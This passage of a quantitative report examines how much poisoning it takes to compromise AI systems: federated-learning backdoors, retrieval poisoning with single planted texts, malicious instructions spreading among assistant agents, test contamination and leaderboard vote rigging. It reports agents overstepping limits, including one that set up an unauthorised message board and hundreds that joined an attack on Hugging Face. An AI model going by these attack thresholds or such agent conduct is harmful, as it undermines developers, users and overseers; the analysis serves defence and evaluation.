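The number of clients per round cancels out, because selecting more clients lets attackers contribute more often but gives each contribution less weight. If the model forgets, *R* is roughly the number of rounds whose effects it retains. In the example, the attackers' 100 contributions over 1,000 rounds can move the model by at most a tenth of *M*, even if it forgets nothing. Attackers would take part about as often as in the main tests by Wang and colleagues, but each contribution would have a weight of one in 1,000, compared with between one in ten and one in 100 in those tests.

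So adding honest clients dilutes a fixed number of attackers, provided the server caps updates. Without a cap, it still helps somewhat if the number of clients selected per round stays the same, because attackers are then selected less often. Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic phone system might have ten million clients or more and select only 100 to 1,000 at a time. But the formula only limits how far the model moves, and a backdoor triggered by rare inputs may need very little movement.

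### Realistic shares of attackers

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that most research assumed far too many attackers. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who can only poison data, and 0.01% for those who break into devices and write their own updates. Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each.

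The experiments measured the loss of overall accuracy on three tasks with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, 25 or 50 selected per round, and 500 or 1,000 rounds of training. With clipping or another simple defence, realistic shares of attackers reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients crafting malicious updates, clipping kept the loss below 5 points. The number of clients selected per round made no noticeable difference under clipping, as the formula above predicts.

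Shejwalkar and colleagues also claim that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but their evidence is weaker. For handwritten characters, when 0.01% of clients write their own updates, they report an accuracy loss of 10 percentage points in the introduction but about 2 in the results. More importantly, they score each run by the best accuracy the model reached in any round. They explain elsewhere that selecting one such attacker stops a model trained by plain averaging from learning anything more. A high score may therefore mean only that the model did well before an attacker was selected. On that task, attackers would be selected about 2.5 times during training.

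The table shows one main experiment from each study. The number of malicious contributions is an expected value where the server chose clients at random.

| Study | Clients | Selected per round | Malicious contributions | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 83,293 | 100 | About 1 in 100 rounds | Attacker's word after a chosen sentence |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 1 per round, for up to 40 rounds | Wrong label for one photograph |
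| Sun and colleagues | 3,383 | 30 | 1 per round or 1 per 10 rounds | 7s by 30 chosen writers read as 1s |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 | 10 | 1 per 10 rounds | One airline's planes labelled as trucks |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 34,000 | 50 | About 2.5 in 500 rounds | Lower accuracy on all inputs |

Much of the disagreement comes from the last column. A model can complete one sentence with the attacker's word while losing almost no overall accuracy, so the small accuracy losses that Shejwalkar and colleagues found don't show that federated learning resists backdoors. They acknowledge that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, whereas it barely lowers overall accuracy even without a defence.

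### When the server can't see individual updates

A client's update can reveal a lot about its data, so some systems use *secure aggregation*, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, then one client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each update then looks like noise to the server, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

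With secure aggregation, the server can no longer measure the length of one update, compare it with the others or trace a bad one to its sender. It can ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client will ignore the request. Sun and colleagues suggest *range proofs*, which would let a client prove that its update is within the limit without revealing it. In 2019, researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this. Unless the server can enforce the limit, secure aggregation leaves it exposed to model replacement by a single client.

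### Fine-tuning and poisoned data on honest devices

More recent work uses federated learning to fine-tune models that already perform well. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, fine-tuned the last layer of a model that recognises sketches, with ten clients taking part in all 50 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled their circles as donuts. Three malicious clients made the model misread 12.6% of circles, but a different group of five had no effect. The three happened to hold 64% of the circles in the training data, while the five held 21%. The attackers' share of the relevant data predicted the harm better than their number did.

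Clients may also hold poisoned data without knowing it, for instance if they downloaded it from a public site. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. They fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters on question-answering data, with ten honest clients over 100 rounds. When 2% of every client's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time. At 6% or more, it worked about 95% of the time.

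Concentrating the poison in fewer clients made it less effective. When 10% of one client's data was poisoned and the other clients' data was clean, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. When 10% of the data in four clients was poisoned, it succeeded just over 60% of the time. If all ten clients held equal amounts of data, the four-client attack poisoned 4% of the total, yet it succeeded less often than spreading 2% across all ten. Perhaps extra poison adds little to the update of a client that has already learned the backdoor. None of these tests held the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data, so they can't show whether a fixed number would be enough.

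Spreading poisoned examples across many clients also defeats defences designed to catch a few bad clients. Krum and another filter kept the attack success rate near zero when fewer than half the clients held poisoned data, but both failed when most did. A small percentage of poisoned examples can reach every client, leaving the server with no clean majority for comparison.

A server that has its own trusted data can instead compare updates with that data. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a defence called FLTrust, which gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to an update computed from 1,000 clean images. It cut a backdoor's success rate from 31% to 4% when five of the ten clients were malicious. It only cut the rate from 55% to 50% when all ten were malicious, because most of each client's data was still clean and the poisoned updates looked largely normal.

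Clients could check their own data before training, but this is difficult when each has little data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) reports that one existing detector missed more poisoned examples, and wrongly flagged more clean ones, as clients' datasets became smaller.

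## When is one bad input or one bad agent enough?

Once a model is in use, one bad input can be enough if it causes irreversible harm or the problem spreads from one agent to others. One bad document can also corrupt an answer if the system reads only a few before replying.

### Failure rates and failure counts

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. Over *n* uses, the expected number of failures is *pn*. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

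1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table shows both quantities for a failure rate of one in a million.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

The expected number of failures is the right measure when each failure does a little harm and the harms add up. If a shop's chatbot sometimes quotes a wrong price and each error costs $20, halving the error rate halves the total cost, however many quotes the chatbot gives.

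The chance of at least one failure matters more when a single failure is irreversible, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a hospital's records. Halving the failure rate may then help very little. At ten million uses, it lowers the chance of at least one failure only from 99.995% to 99.3%. To make such a failure unlikely, the developer must bring *pn* well below one.

When failures cluster, their expected number stays the same, but a run with no failures becomes more likely. In Hu and colleagues' mid-sized model, for example, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on about half of the tasks. If the tries had been independent, with the same average success rate, it would have worked at least once on 97.5% of them.

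Small differences between failure rates are easy to miss in a short test. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in expected failures over the same number of requests. That ratio depends on whether the tester counts only harmful answers or includes gibberish and failures to refuse.

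### What a clean test record shows

A model with failure rate *p* passes all of *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*). That probability falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate (the *rule of three*).

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. For an irreversible harm, a developer might want at most a 5% chance of any failure in a million uses. Establishing that with the same confidence would take about 58 million tests without a failure.

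### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information out of each test query. Testers usually record only whether the model's answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer, which is informative even when it is one in a million and no harmful answer appears. If *n* queries have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one produces a harmful answer is

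1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Much of this risk often comes from the few worst queries, so the forecast depends on how dangerous the worst query becomes as the number of queries grows. The team found that if the worst query's probability of producing a harmful answer is 10^(−*x*), each tenfold increase in queries multiplies *x* by roughly the same factor. Suppose *x* is 8 for the worst of 100 queries and 6 for the worst of 1,000. The factor is then 0.75, so the forecast for *x* is 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst of 100,000, which is a probability of about 1 in 2,400. In practice, the team fitted this pattern to the ten most dangerous queries in the test set.

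The main experiments covered requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the worst query were that close 72% of the time, but the average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of around 3,000 or more on average. About a third of forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. When the team used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance that at least one query would succeed, the average error was a factor of about 20.

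Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and they drew the test queries and later queries from the same source, whereas real users may ask different things. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that such forecasts tend to be too low when deployment includes a rare type of input that the test set lacks. It proposes training models so that their worst cases follow a more predictable pattern, but this training can't reveal a type of input nobody has tested.

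Another approach makes rare failures common enough to measure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then weights each by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000 tries, and each is 100,000 times less likely under the original. Those 1,000 samples then give an estimated failure rate of 0.1 ÷ 100,000, or one in a million. The estimate applies to one query, so the developer still needs to know which queries users will send.

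Direct simulation of deployment has the opposite limitation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation estimates how common behaviours are under realistic prompts but is less precise for very rare behaviours.

### Retrieval from a large collection

Many chatbots use *retrieval-augmented generation*, which searches a collection of documents and gives the model only the top few results along with the user's question. If the collection has ten million documents and the model reads five, one planted document among the five is 0.00001% of the collection but 20% of the documents the model reads.

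The relevant clean data here are only the few texts that rank highly for the same question.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) used five planted texts per question, enough to fill every slot in a system that retrieves five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number to one, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) is another single-shot attack. If a model followed the majority of five documents, an attacker would need to plant three. An attack with one text can work only if the model gives that text more weight than the others, so having mostly unpoisoned documents among those retrieved doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

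The attacker's work therefore depends on how many questions they want to corrupt. Corrupting 1,000 questions at five texts each takes 5,000 texts, whether the collection holds one million documents or one billion. A text may affect more than one question, but *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* notes that a text written for one question can leave answers to related questions correct.

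Unlike poison in training data, a planted document stops affecting new answers once the operator deletes it, unless an agent has already copied its contents elsewhere.

### A simple epidemic model

Honest agents can outvote a faulty one, but not if it first makes enough of them faulty too. Let *R* be the average number of other agents to which each compromised agent passes the problem. If *s* agents are compromised at the start, the number newly compromised in round *g* is about

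*s* × *R*^*g*,

as long as most agents are still clean. With *R* = 2, one compromised agent leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round. Starting with 100 agents produces 800 in the third round and 1,600 in the fourth, so a hundredfold larger start saves only six or seven rounds.

When *R* is below one, the spread dies out after about *s*/(1 − *R*) agents have been compromised, including the *s* initial cases. With *R* = 0.5, one initial case leads to a total of two, and 100 lead to 200. The starting number therefore determines the size of the harm when *R* is below one, but mainly affects its timing when *R* is above one.

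If transmissions are random and independent, a chain that starts with one agent dies out early about 42% of the time, even with *R* = 1.5. With three separate chains, all three die out early only about 7% of the time.

*R* depends on both the agents and the network. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each contact passes on the problem with probability *p*, the problem spreads when a compromised agent contacts more than 1/*p* others. *R* also falls as clean agents run out, so the spread follows an S-shaped curve. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation that showed this pattern.

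Making some agents immune lowers *R* in the same way. If immune agents are spread evenly through the network, the problem dies out when their share exceeds 1 − 1/*R*, which is half the agents at *R* = 2. The defender therefore needs to immunize a certain proportion of the agents, even though the attacker may need to compromise only one.

### Simulated outbreaks

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured *R* in simulated populations of 30 personal assistants. The assistants had no direct contact or shared memory, but they read and wrote documents that their users exchanged. Some saved a malicious instruction and copied it into later documents. The researchers ran each of four models in three populations and started each run with three poisoned documents.

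| Model used by every assistant | *R*, agents compromised by step 15 | *R*, steps 16–30 | Share of agents compromised by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 0.9 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 | 0.6 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 | 0.7 | 90–100% |

These figures fit the epidemic model, with *R* above one at first and below one later, but each early value comes from only 19 to 30 agents. One Kimi agent infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early *R* would be about 1.4.

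The spread was also uneven, which averages don't show. Of the compromised agents, 53% infected no other agent, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. In ten of the 12 runs, one starting document led to more than half of all cases. The other two starting documents mostly served as backups, as the model would predict for *R* above one.

The experimental setup made spread easier than it might be in a real deployment. Every assistant in a run used the same model, and the software did not screen what assistants saved to memory. The researchers also tailored the attack to each model in advance, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. An attacker facing a mix of models, some of them monitored, would probably achieve a lower *R*.

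Papadopoulos and colleagues studied ideas that agents spread by persuasion. Pairs of agents exchanged messages, then lost their conversation history and kept only their files. When the idea was an instruction to perform some action, about half of the attempts to pass it on after the first step succeeded, so each agent would have to meet about two others to keep it spreading. Some models resisted completely, and a short warning in an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost totally immune.

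The messages were much harder to spread in a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the effect. The team's usual method for developing the messages failed there, although a version that also used conventional malware had moderate success with one model. On the real Moltbook, the team found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence of very successful spread.

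Agents may also start a problem without an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how often an agent begins harmful behaviour from how readily others adopt it. Across 20 scenarios, four models carried out a harmful action 0–5% of the time on normal tasks, but 40–95% when they inherited harmful work already in progress. Twenty tests are too few to estimate the rate of rare events, because even with no failures the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%. The researchers supplied the harmful work themselves, so the experiment did not show agents spreading it unaided.

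A real incident in July 2026 came closer to that. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one OpenAI agent set up an unauthorised message board, about 1,200 agents joined, and about 700 took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Those counts do not give a value for *R*, because agents found a shared board instead of passing the problem from one to the next, and many had the same reason to join, having been unintentionally given impossible tasks.

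## How much contamination does it take to mislead an evaluation?

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. It makes an evaluation misleading when it changes the score by more than the margin a decision depends on, which can be twenty percentage points or a single answer. The size of the change depends on the share of the questions that leaked and how well the model memorized them. Memorization depends partly on how often each question appeared in training.

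### Leaks and margins

Suppose a model would score *p* without a leak, and a share *c* of the questions has leaked. If those questions are typical, the model would have answered a share *p* of them correctly anyway. Memorising all of them therefore raises its score by at most

*c*(1 − *p*).

If 5% of the questions leak, a model that would have scored 80% on both the leaked questions and the full test gains at most one point. If it would have missed every leaked question, it can gain as much as five points.

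A one-point rise in a model's score hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether it can pass an exam with a pass mark of 60%, but it can change how two models rank. On 1,000 questions, models at 80% and 81% differ by ten answers, so a leak of 5% of the questions can raise the weaker model to a tie. If the weaker model scores *p*, closing a gap of *g* takes a leak of at least *g*/(1 − *p*). Rankings are therefore easier to upset on hard tests, where scores are low. Closing a one-point gap takes a leak of 20% of the questions if the weaker model scores 95%, but only 1.4% if it scores 30%.

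If both models had memorised the same 5% of the questions, they would score 81% and 81.95%, and the order would stay the same.

Even less contamination can mislead a safety test. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 prompts. A model that would fail on just one prompt will pass if it has memorised a safe reply to it, so contaminating 0.1% of the test is enough. A random leak of 10% of the prompts has only a 10% chance of including that one, and if the model fails on three, only about a 0.1% chance of including all three. But a developer who trains on the prompts that the model failed will fix all of those failures, without necessarily making the model safer on new prompts.

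Leaked prompts also weaken the evidence from an evaluation with no failures. If a model passes all 3,000 prompts but a third of them leaked, only the other 2,000 count, and the upper bound on its failure rate under the rule of three rises from 0.1% to 0.15%.

### How many copies does it take?

Several teams have planted test questions in training data to measure how much a model gains from them.

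In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on web text and questions from seven multiple-choice tests. They inserted each question between 4 and 144 times and compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions.

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) inserted translation exercises 1, 10 or 100 times. They measured the result in BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matches a human translation.

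In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues inserted up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test into training data. The test has 5,000 competition problems, and models must write out a solution to each. Wei and colleagues also included test questions among the texts they inserted into the *Hubble* models' training data.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Copies of each item | Gain |
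|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million | 5 billion | 40 | 12 | 18 percentage points |
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million | 37 billion | 300 | 12 | None detectable |
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million | 2.5 billion | 20 | 4 | 6 percentage points |
| Bordt and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 20 | 4 | 16 percentage points |
| Kocyigit and colleagues | 1 billion | 325 billion | 325 | 1 to 100 | Up to about 9 BLEU points |
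| Kocyigit and colleagues | 8 billion | 325 billion | 41 | 1 to 100 | Up to 30 BLEU points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34 to 344 million | 0.7 to 7 billion | 20 | 10 | Almost none |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 34 to 344 million | 0.7 to 7 billion | 20 | About 100 | Close to the maximum |
| Wei and colleagues | 1.2 and 8.3 billion | 100 billion | About 83 and 12 | 1 | Higher accuracy on three tests |

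The gain depends on the total amount of training text as well as the number of copies. In the first two rows, the same model saw each question 12 times, but the gain vanished when it trained on 7.5 times as much text. The *Hubble* models showed the same dilution.

A question's share of the training text doesn't predict the gain by itself either. Between the third and fourth rows, that share fell to a thirteenth, but the gain more than doubled because the larger model retained more from each copy.

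The number of copies divided by the number of tokens per parameter may be a better guide. Bordt and colleagues planted questions in two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, and tracked how the effect faded. The larger model had 5.9 times as many parameters and needed 5.9 times as much new text to forget the same amount. In the forgetting formula given earlier, τ, the length of a memory in tokens, therefore grows in proportion to the model's parameter count. In a long training run, the remaining effect of *k* copies is then proportional to *k* divided by the tokens per parameter.

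That is an extrapolation from two models, but it fits some of the other results. Kocyigit and colleagues trained both of their models on the same data, and the average gain was 2.5 times as large in the bigger one, which had fewer tokens per parameter. Schaeffer and colleagues kept their models at 20 tokens per parameter, and scores jumped at around 100 copies, although those copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training data and only 2% of the largest's.

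The number of copies needed also depends on what the model has to recall. To answer a multiple-choice question, it only has to give the right option a higher probability than the others, but to reproduce a written solution, it must get hundreds of tokens right in a row. If it picks each correct token with a probability of 99%, it will reproduce a 400-token solution 1.8% of the time; at 99.9%, it will do so 67% of the time. This helps explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found that, with 1,000 copies, the score was about forty times lower when the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities than when it always took the most likely one.

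### Forgetting a leaked test

A model can forget even a heavily repeated question if it then trains on enough new text. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions up to 144 times early in the training of their smallest model. About 12 billion tokens later, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it had never seen. When they recycled the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text, the model kept some of its advantage on the inserted questions.

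Inserting four tests four times each into OLMo-7B's training data raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain.

Models forget earlier training data partly because of *weight decay*, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting, so about e^(−γλ*T*) of an earlier update is left after *T* steps. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot faster than this formula implies, and estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten what it saw in the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B, a much larger model from Meta, what it saw in the first 10%.

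These estimates are less reassuring for a test that many websites have copied, because its copies are usually scattered throughout training. Kocyigit and colleagues found that evenly spread copies inflated the final score more than the same number bunched together at any one stage, and Bordt and colleagues saw a similar pattern.

### Do leaks change the order of models?

The small models' gains came mostly from recalling particular wording. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to nearly zero at every level of contamination. Wei and colleagues inserted reworded questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, into the training data, and the models still did no better than guessing on the originals.

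An auditor can therefore look for leaks by rewording a test. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the rankings of 47 public models on 3,691 original questions and on reworded versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect large leaks. One model that researchers had deliberately trained on a set of school mathematics problems fell 17 places when they reworded the problems.

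Xiao and Cheng argue that contamination raised most models' scores by similar amounts. In their simulations, the ranking changed substantially only when contamination gave some models an advantage of about 16 percentage points. In 95% of real cases, they measured an advantage of 3.5 points or less.

The study's title claims more than a correlation can support. If first place swapped with second, third with fourth, and so on down a list of 47 models, the Spearman correlation, the usual measure for rankings, would still be 0.997. The study is good evidence that leaks rarely move a model from the bottom of a table to the top, but much weaker evidence about whether the right model is in first place. It also covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

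Testing a model on reworded questions can also miss leaks. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that this kind of audit missed between about half and all of the effect of planted questions, since a model may also improve on the reworded versions. Xiao and Cheng found that their main test didn't detect models trained on reworded questions, although newly written questions did. Using new questions for the whole comparison gave a correlation of 0.972, and the noise added by a different set of questions partly explains why it wasn't higher.

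### Leaderboards built on votes

Some leaderboards have no fixed questions to leak. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first.

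| Leaderboard | Votes | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The leaderboard with the most votes was the easiest to change, and the one with the fewest was the hardest. The gap between the top two models matters most. MT-bench also used expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions, which Huang and colleagues think made it more robust.

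Both decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were upsets, in which a version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets are influential because a vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to how far the result is from the formula's prediction. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up.

### Finding the most influential data

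Checking every pair of votes on Chatbot Arena would mean recalculating the ranking about 1.65 billion times. Huang and colleagues instead used a shortcut from Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, which works as follows:

1. Give every data point a weight of 1, and calculate the result of interest, such as the gap between two models' scores.
2. For each point *n*, calculate ψ_n, the rate at which the result changes as that point's weight changes. Removing the point changes the result by about −ψ_n.
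3. Sort the points by ψ_n and remove the few that together should change the result most in the chosen direction.
4. Recalculate the result without them.

The last step confirms any change that the shortcut predicts. The search can still miss a smaller set, so a leaderboard that passes the check may not be robust.

Broderick and colleagues found that one observation out of 16,500 determined whether a study of small loans in Mexico showed average profits rising or falling.

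Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily make a result less sensitive to the removal of a small share of the data. Suppose a million values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero and chance is a very unlikely explanation. But removing the highest 1% of the values makes the mean negative, and the same would happen with a billion values. The share that must be removed to change the sign depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread of the data, whereas the standard error also shrinks as the sample grows.

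This test measures how fragile a ranking is, not how easy it is to attack. An attacker outside the site can't delete two well-chosen votes and has to add new ones.

### Rigged votes

Adding votes takes much more work than the table might suggest. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that moving a model up or down one place on Chatbot Arena takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving up four places took 381 votes for the lowest-ranked model in the study and 3,127 for the fifth-ranked model, partly because higher-ranked models tend to already have more votes.

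An attacker also needs many more visits than votes, because the site chooses which two models to show. If it picked evenly from 100 models, a given model would appear in 2% of pairs, and casting 1,000 votes on it would take about 50,000 visits.

An attacker trying to raise one model's rank on Chatbot Arena can waste fewer visits by also voting on pairs that don't include it, to lower its rivals' ranks. In an idealised test in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places this way, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included it.

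*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that rigging under 2% of about 100,000 votes could move many models up two or three places. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the number of rigged votes needed should grow in proportion to the dataset if the gaps between models' scores stay the same, so this attack should be measured by the share of votes rigged, not the number. If developers' models become closer in score, the share needed will fall.

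The attacker must also work out which model wrote each answer. Fleisig and colleagues identified open models with over 80% precision by checking which one would have been most likely to write the text. For models available only through a company's service, a simpler comparison was right about 40% to 50% of the time.

A leaderboard can also be manipulated without dishonest votes. A developer enters extra copies of a model that loses to the developer's main model but usually beats a rival, which lowers the rival's average. In one test, ten copies moved a model from 19th place to 4th. The original list had only 55 models, so ten was a large addition. The live site has about 300 and may be harder to manipulate.

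### The best of many attempts

A developer can also gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4.

The number of attempts matters here. If 27 versions of a model are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. With a standard error of ten points, the developer gains about 20 points without improving the model.

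Arena, which runs the site, replied that the real effect is small. It estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. That is plausible, since the highest score among 50 equally good versions would be about 2.2 standard errors too high, which implies a standard error of about five points. But the bias disappears only if the published score comes to depend mainly on votes cast after the developer chose the version. Arena said it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

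The two sides also disagree about access to data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the site's data, and reports that training on such data improved results on a related test, ArenaHard, by up to 112%. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the figure doesn't show how much a developer would gain on the live leaderboard. This objection is fair, but a developer that trains on the site's prompts could still fit its model to what visitors tend to ask.

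### Wrong answers in the test

Even an uncontaminated model can get a misleading score if the test's answers are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets.

If a share *e* of the answer key is wrong and models rarely give the same wrong answers, a model that answers a share *p* of the questions correctly scores about *p*(1 − *e*). At an error rate of 3.3%, models that answer 80% and 81% of the questions correctly would score about 77.4% and 78.3%, so their order would stay the same.

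Errors in the answer key matter more when models are close to perfect. Two models with true accuracies of 98% and 99% differ by ten answers on a 1,000-question test, but the key has 33 wrong answers. A model that has memorised the key can outscore a more accurate model by repeating those errors. A perfect model would score only 96.7%, so a higher score suggests that the model has seen the answers or shares the test writers' misconceptions.

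Grading software can cause larger errors. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program scored MATH's own reference solutions at only about 70%. They helped its developers fix the fault and warn that some scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

### What a contamination percentage leaves out

Developers often report contamination as the percentage of test questions that overlap with their training data. That percentage depends on what they count as an overlap. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a check of a 1-billion-parameter model that looked for matching runs of tokens. On DROP, a reading test, contamination had a statistically significant effect when the check used runs of 13 tokens, but not when it used runs of 20.

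Overlap also doesn't show how much a score rose. *LeakScale* (2026) points out that a question can appear in training without changing the model's answer, while a short piece of leaked information can change the answer without leaving an obvious match. Kocyigit and colleagues found that 100 copies of translation exercises from Yoruba, a language they had otherwise left out of the training data, gave no benefit. That test was 100% contaminated, yet the model still scored only 1.3 out of 100.

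## What must defences do when the attacker needs only a fixed number?

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack, a defence must keep the number that reach training below that threshold or limit what they can do to the model, because shrinking their share of the corpus isn't enough to stop the attack.

### How much a filter must catch

Suppose an attacker gets 100,000 poisoned documents into the text from which a developer builds a training set, and 250 are enough for the attack to succeed. The developer's filter must then catch more than 99.75% of the poisoned documents to prevent it. If the attacker places *A* documents and needs *n*, the filter must catch a fraction greater than 1 − *n*/*A*. With a million poisoned documents, the requirement rises to more than 99.975%.

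If the attack instead needs 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, the same 100,000 documents are too few even before any filtering.

That comparison depends on the threshold as well as the unit. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports that a gibberish backdoor survived later training with only 0.001% of the data poisoned. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that share is about 1,550 documents, so the filter would have to catch about 98.5% of the 100,000 poisoned documents. In a corpus of 32 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek's, the same share is about 190,000 documents, which is more than the 100,000, so the attack would again fall short.

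A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents forces the attacker to submit 25,000 instead of 250. This may not be much of an obstacle, because a language model can write the extra documents cheaply. Attackers can also test their documents against filters whose code is public. Hu and colleagues note that their more effective poison was ordinary prose, which has no chat formatting for a filter to detect.

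Some poisoned data is almost impossible to filter out. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, fine-tuned models on short answers from a model instructed to love a target, such as the United Kingdom. They removed every visible reference to the target, but the fine-tuned models still came to favour it. The attack survived 11 defences, including one in which another model reworded every answer. But its strength varied with the share of poisoned examples, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Adding clean data might therefore help where filtering fails, although this comparison covers only a doubling of the data.

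### False alarms

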